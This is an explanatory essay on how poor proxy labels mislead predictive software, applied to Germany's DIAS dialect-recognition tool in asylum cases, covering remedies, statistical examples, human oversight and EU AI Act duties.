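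The interpreter who gives the instructions could also influence the result. Suppose 150 Syrians who grew up in Damascus are randomly assigned to hear either a Syrian or an Egyptian interpreter. The software returns "Levantine" for 84 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second. With 75 people in each group, the margin of error for this 9-point difference is about 13 points, so the interpreter could have no effect or a large one. With 400 in each group, the margin would be under 6 points.

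Even if the interpreter clearly affected the result, the software might have recognised the speech correctly. People adjust their speech to their listener, so the person might have sounded more Egyptian. The mistake would then be to treat that speech as evidence of where the person grew up.

Coston's test could show whether the output predicts the experts' dialect label better than it predicts which BAMF office made the recording. The auditor would need to correct for base rates. If half the speakers were Levantine and one office had made 5 per cent of the recordings, always predicting the base rate would give a log loss of 0.69 for dialect and 0.20 for office. Without the correction, even good software might fail the test.

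These tests cover only the step from recording to dialect. A model that predicts persecution risk would need different tests. If its developers had trained it on past decisions and used the branch that handled each case as an input, an auditor could change only the branch in an Afghan applicant's file, from Eisenhüttenstadt to Heidelberg. His score should stay the same, because the change doesn't affect the danger he faces in Afghanistan.

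## What can be done once a label is known to be a poor proxy?

An asylum office that finds that its label is a poor proxy for the question it must decide can change the label, the model or how officials use the result. Which of these helps depends on where the error comes from and what else the office knows.

### Choosing a closer label

The most direct remedy is to predict something closer to the target. This worked for the American health software because the hospital had records of illness as well as spending. When the true answers are expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest getting them for a small sample. Even if the sample is too small to train a model, developers can use it to compare models trained on the proxy.

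For dialect software, the label closest to nationality that speech can support is the place where someone grew up. BAMF could record people whose past addresses it knows and label the recordings "Damascus" or "Deir ez-Zor" instead of "Levantine" or "Iraqi". This would remove the inference from dialect to place, but finer labels are harder to recognise, and nationality would still have to be inferred from the childhood home. For persecution, there may be no better label to choose because of the selective labels problem.

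### Leaving out an input

Developers often give a model every input they have and expect it to ignore the useless ones, but this can backfire. In the earlier example of two men with the same arrest record, including their neighbourhoods made the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting offences.

The theorem behind the example, by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, compares two predictions of the proxy Y (arrest). One uses the neighbourhood N as well as the other inputs X, and the other uses only X:

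- larger model: E[Y | X, N]
- smaller model: E[Y | X]

If the larger model's predictions have a zero or negative covariance with the true outcome Y\* (offending) among people with the same X, the smaller model predicts Y\* at least as well. The reason lies in how squared error breaks down for any prediction Ŷ:

E[(Ŷ − Y\*)²] = E[Y\*²] + E[Ŷ²] − 2E[Y\*Ŷ]

The first term doesn't depend on the model. Adding N spreads the predictions out, which can only raise the second term. Adding N is worthwhile only if the predictions also follow the truth more closely, raising E[Y\*Ŷ] by enough to compensate, and this doesn't happen when the covariance is zero or negative.

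The size of the effect can be calculated from the settings of the researchers' simulated example, for the case where offending is unrelated to neighbourhood. Errors are scaled so that predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1.

| Prediction based on | Squared error for arrests | Squared error for offending |
|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
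| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood makes the model clearly better at predicting arrests, but worse at predicting offending than if it knew nothing about anyone.

More data wouldn't help, because 1.14 is already the figure for a model that has unlimited data and makes the best possible use of them. A real model trained on a few thousand cases only approximates E[Y | X, N]. A larger model trained on more cases would approximate it more closely, so it would predict arrests more accurately but still make the same mistake about offending.

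Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on data that imitate the American hospital's records. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and another to predict it from only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic illnesses the following year, regardless of how many places the care programme had. Using it also brought more Black patients into the programme.

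If the label's errors are random and unrelated to the inputs, developers should keep every input. Otherwise, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution with inputs that have no obvious connection to the risk itself.

An asylum office that trains a model on past decisions should leave the branch that handled each case out of the model's inputs, because the branch helps to predict the decision but not the danger. The model would still learn any mistakes that all the branches make. For DIAS, this remedy offers little to someone who grew up in exile, because the dialect itself misleads the official.

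### Modelling how the label goes wrong

Leaving out the neighbourhood also discards useful information, because two arrests in a heavily policed area suggest fewer offences than they would elsewhere. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) keeps such information and uses it to correct the label. Its measurement model treats the true outcome as unknown and describes how it produces the recorded one. In the arrests example, a model that specified this process exactly would have an error of 0.97 for offending, slightly lower than the 0.98 from past arrests alone.

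They also tried the method on diabetes, using an American health survey that recorded both diagnoses and blood sugar. An estimated 29 per cent of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance. Suppose an insured and an uninsured person each have a 10 per cent chance of having diabetes. A model trained on diagnoses would estimate about 8.4 per cent for the insured person and 7.1 per cent for the uninsured person. Dividing each estimate by the share of diabetics in that group who are diagnosed, 0.84 and 0.71, gives the correct 10 per cent for both.

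Mikhaeil and colleagues use a more detailed model, which assumes that a doctor diagnoses diabetes once its severity passes a threshold, and that this threshold is higher for people without insurance. The researchers set the thresholds from published studies and trained the model on diagnoses alone. Its predictions came close to those of a model trained on blood test results. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, with or without insurance status as an input.

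The thresholds are the weak point, because nobody can tell from diagnosis records how many people doctors have missed. Without good outside evidence, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend trying a range of values to see how much the predictions change. They are pessimistic about crime, where nobody can observe the true rate. A correction may also require information, such as race, that the law forbids a decision-maker to use.

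A measurement model of nationality would need estimates of how often each dialect occurs among Syrians and among people who falsely claim to be Syrian, ideally with separate estimates for those who grew up abroad. It could also use other labels, such as a judgement of the applicant's local knowledge, if it allowed for the overlap between them. BAMF would have to collect most of these figures first, for example through the passport study described earlier.

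### Reporting only what the label supports

The software could list every dialect that fits the recording instead of naming only one. Conformal prediction is a standard method for choosing the list. Developers run the software on, say, 999 recordings whose dialect they know, and note the probability it gives to the correct dialect each time. They then find the highest threshold that at least 900 of these probabilities meet. If that threshold is 8 per cent, the report for a new applicant lists every dialect with a probability of 8 per cent or more. In the published example of 85 per cent Gulf, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi, it would list Gulf and Levantine.

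The correct dialect will then be on the list at least 90 per cent of the time if applicants' recordings resemble the 999. The 90 per cent figure is an average, so the list could still omit the correct dialect much more often for a minority.

The report should also name the places where a dialect is spoken. "Iraqi" could become "Iraq or eastern Syria". In the invented audit of 1,000 Syrian passport holders, reports supported the claims of only 10 of the 100 people from eastern Syria, although 85 of the labels were correct. With the new wording, about 95 of the 100 reports would be compatible with the person's claim. This change would not help the 100 Syrians who grew up in Egypt, because no accurate map of Egyptian Arabic includes Syria. Their reports would need a different warning, that the result indicates where someone probably learned to speak and is not evidence about their parents.

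Sometimes it is best for a classifier to return no result. DIAS already recommends a new recording when the sound is poor, and it could also return no result when too many dialects fit or when it has no label for the way people speak in the place the applicant claims to be from. Officials would have to treat this as missing information. If they took it as a sign that the applicant was hiding something, returning no result would be worse than giving a vague one.

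A list of every country the speaker could plausibly come from will often be too long to help an official choose between Syria and its neighbours. This is a drawback of using a list, but giving a single label would only hide the same uncertainty.

### Withdrawing the tool

If officials decide just as well without the classifier's result, or if it does more harm than good, the office should stop using it. BAMF has done this for one language, Pashto. It could also stop testing groups whose dialects have no label of their own, such as Sudanese and Yemeni applicants.

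The argument against withdrawing the classifier is that officials might rely on something worse, such as an interpreter's passing remark about an accent. Such remarks are also evidence from speech, but nobody records how often they are wrong.

### Is it enough that a person decides?

The German government defends DIAS mainly by saying that the result is only a hint and an official makes the decision. This is a serious argument, because a person can correct for a mismatch between dialect and nationality, which better software can't do. An official who learns that the applicant lived in Cairo from the age of five can see why a Syrian might speak Egyptian Arabic. But the official has to ask where the applicant has lived and understand that a correct dialect label can still point to the wrong country.

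Beck reports on Verfassungsblog that BAMF doesn't properly train its staff in how DIAS works or what its limits are. It also doesn't specifically train them to deal with automation bias (following a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong) or selective adherence (following it mainly when it fits what they already believe).

The experimental evidence on these two habits is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment they followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants in a later experiment did not show this pattern, but that experiment took place soon after a Dutch scandal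 over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful. The employment caseworkers mentioned earlier had the opposite problem and largely ignored their program.

None of these people were deciding asylum claims. Selective adherence seems the more worrying possibility for DIAS, because an official who already doubts an applicant could take an unfavourable report as confirmation and dismiss a favourable one as a software error.

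The invented thousand applicants show how good the human check would have to be. The 85 per cent classifier flagged 230 Syrians and 50 other people. Suppose that after the interview the official rejects a share *a* of the flagged Syrians and a share *b* of the others. The official makes fewer mistakes than someone who believes everyone only if

230a < 50b

An official who catches 60 per cent of the false claims can therefore wrongly reject at most 13 per cent of the flagged Syrians. If wrongly rejecting a Syrian is ten times as bad as accepting a false claim, the limit falls to 1.3 per cent.

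Defenders of DIAS can reply that courts and officials often use imperfect evidence, such as witnesses who may misremember and documents that may be forged. Weak evidence still improves decisions if the people using it know how weak it is and the applicant can challenge it. This is right in principle, and it would justify telling an official that an unfavourable result raises the chance of a false claim from, say, 10 to 18 per cent.

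DIAS doesn't yet meet either condition. Nobody has published the figures needed to decide how much weight its results should carry, and applicants have limited means of challenging them. According to Beck, applicants can object at the interview and offer other evidence, but they can't find out how the software classified their speech or how much the result influenced the decision. In June 2026 no court case about DIAS was pending. It would help to give applicants the recording, the full list of percentages and the chance to get a linguist's report. It would also help to ask officials to write down, before they open the DIAS report, where an applicant has lived and which dialects they would therefore expect.

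### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists helping authorities to examine asylum applications as a high-risk use of AI. Such systems remain legal, but their developers and users have extra duties, including human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that leaving the decision to a person does not exempt a system from the high-risk category.

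A developer can claim an exemption for a system that only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Under the Commission's draft, preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system qualify only if their output doesn't materially influence the examination of an individual case. If BAMF argued that DIAS merely prepares the interview, the exemption would be hard to defend, because BAMF puts the DIAS report in the applicant's file so that officials can base questions on it.

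Several of the Act's requirements are directly relevant to poor proxies. Developers must examine their assumptions about what their data measure and represent, and design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a public authority must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

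These rules don't clearly require anyone to test dialect software against nationality. Much depends on the purpose the developer declares. If the purpose is "to recognise dialects", a recognition rate of 85 per cent is relevant evidence of accuracy. If it is "to indicate country of origin", the same figure is much less informative, because it doesn't measure how reliably a dialect indicates the speaker's country.

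The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as asylum from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amendment also softened a duty that already applies. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but need not guarantee any particular level. BAMF's training on DIAS falls under this duty.

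Systems already in service before 2 December 2027 generally have to follow the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. BAMF has used DIAS since 2017, so it probably has until August 2030 to comply unless it redesigns the software.
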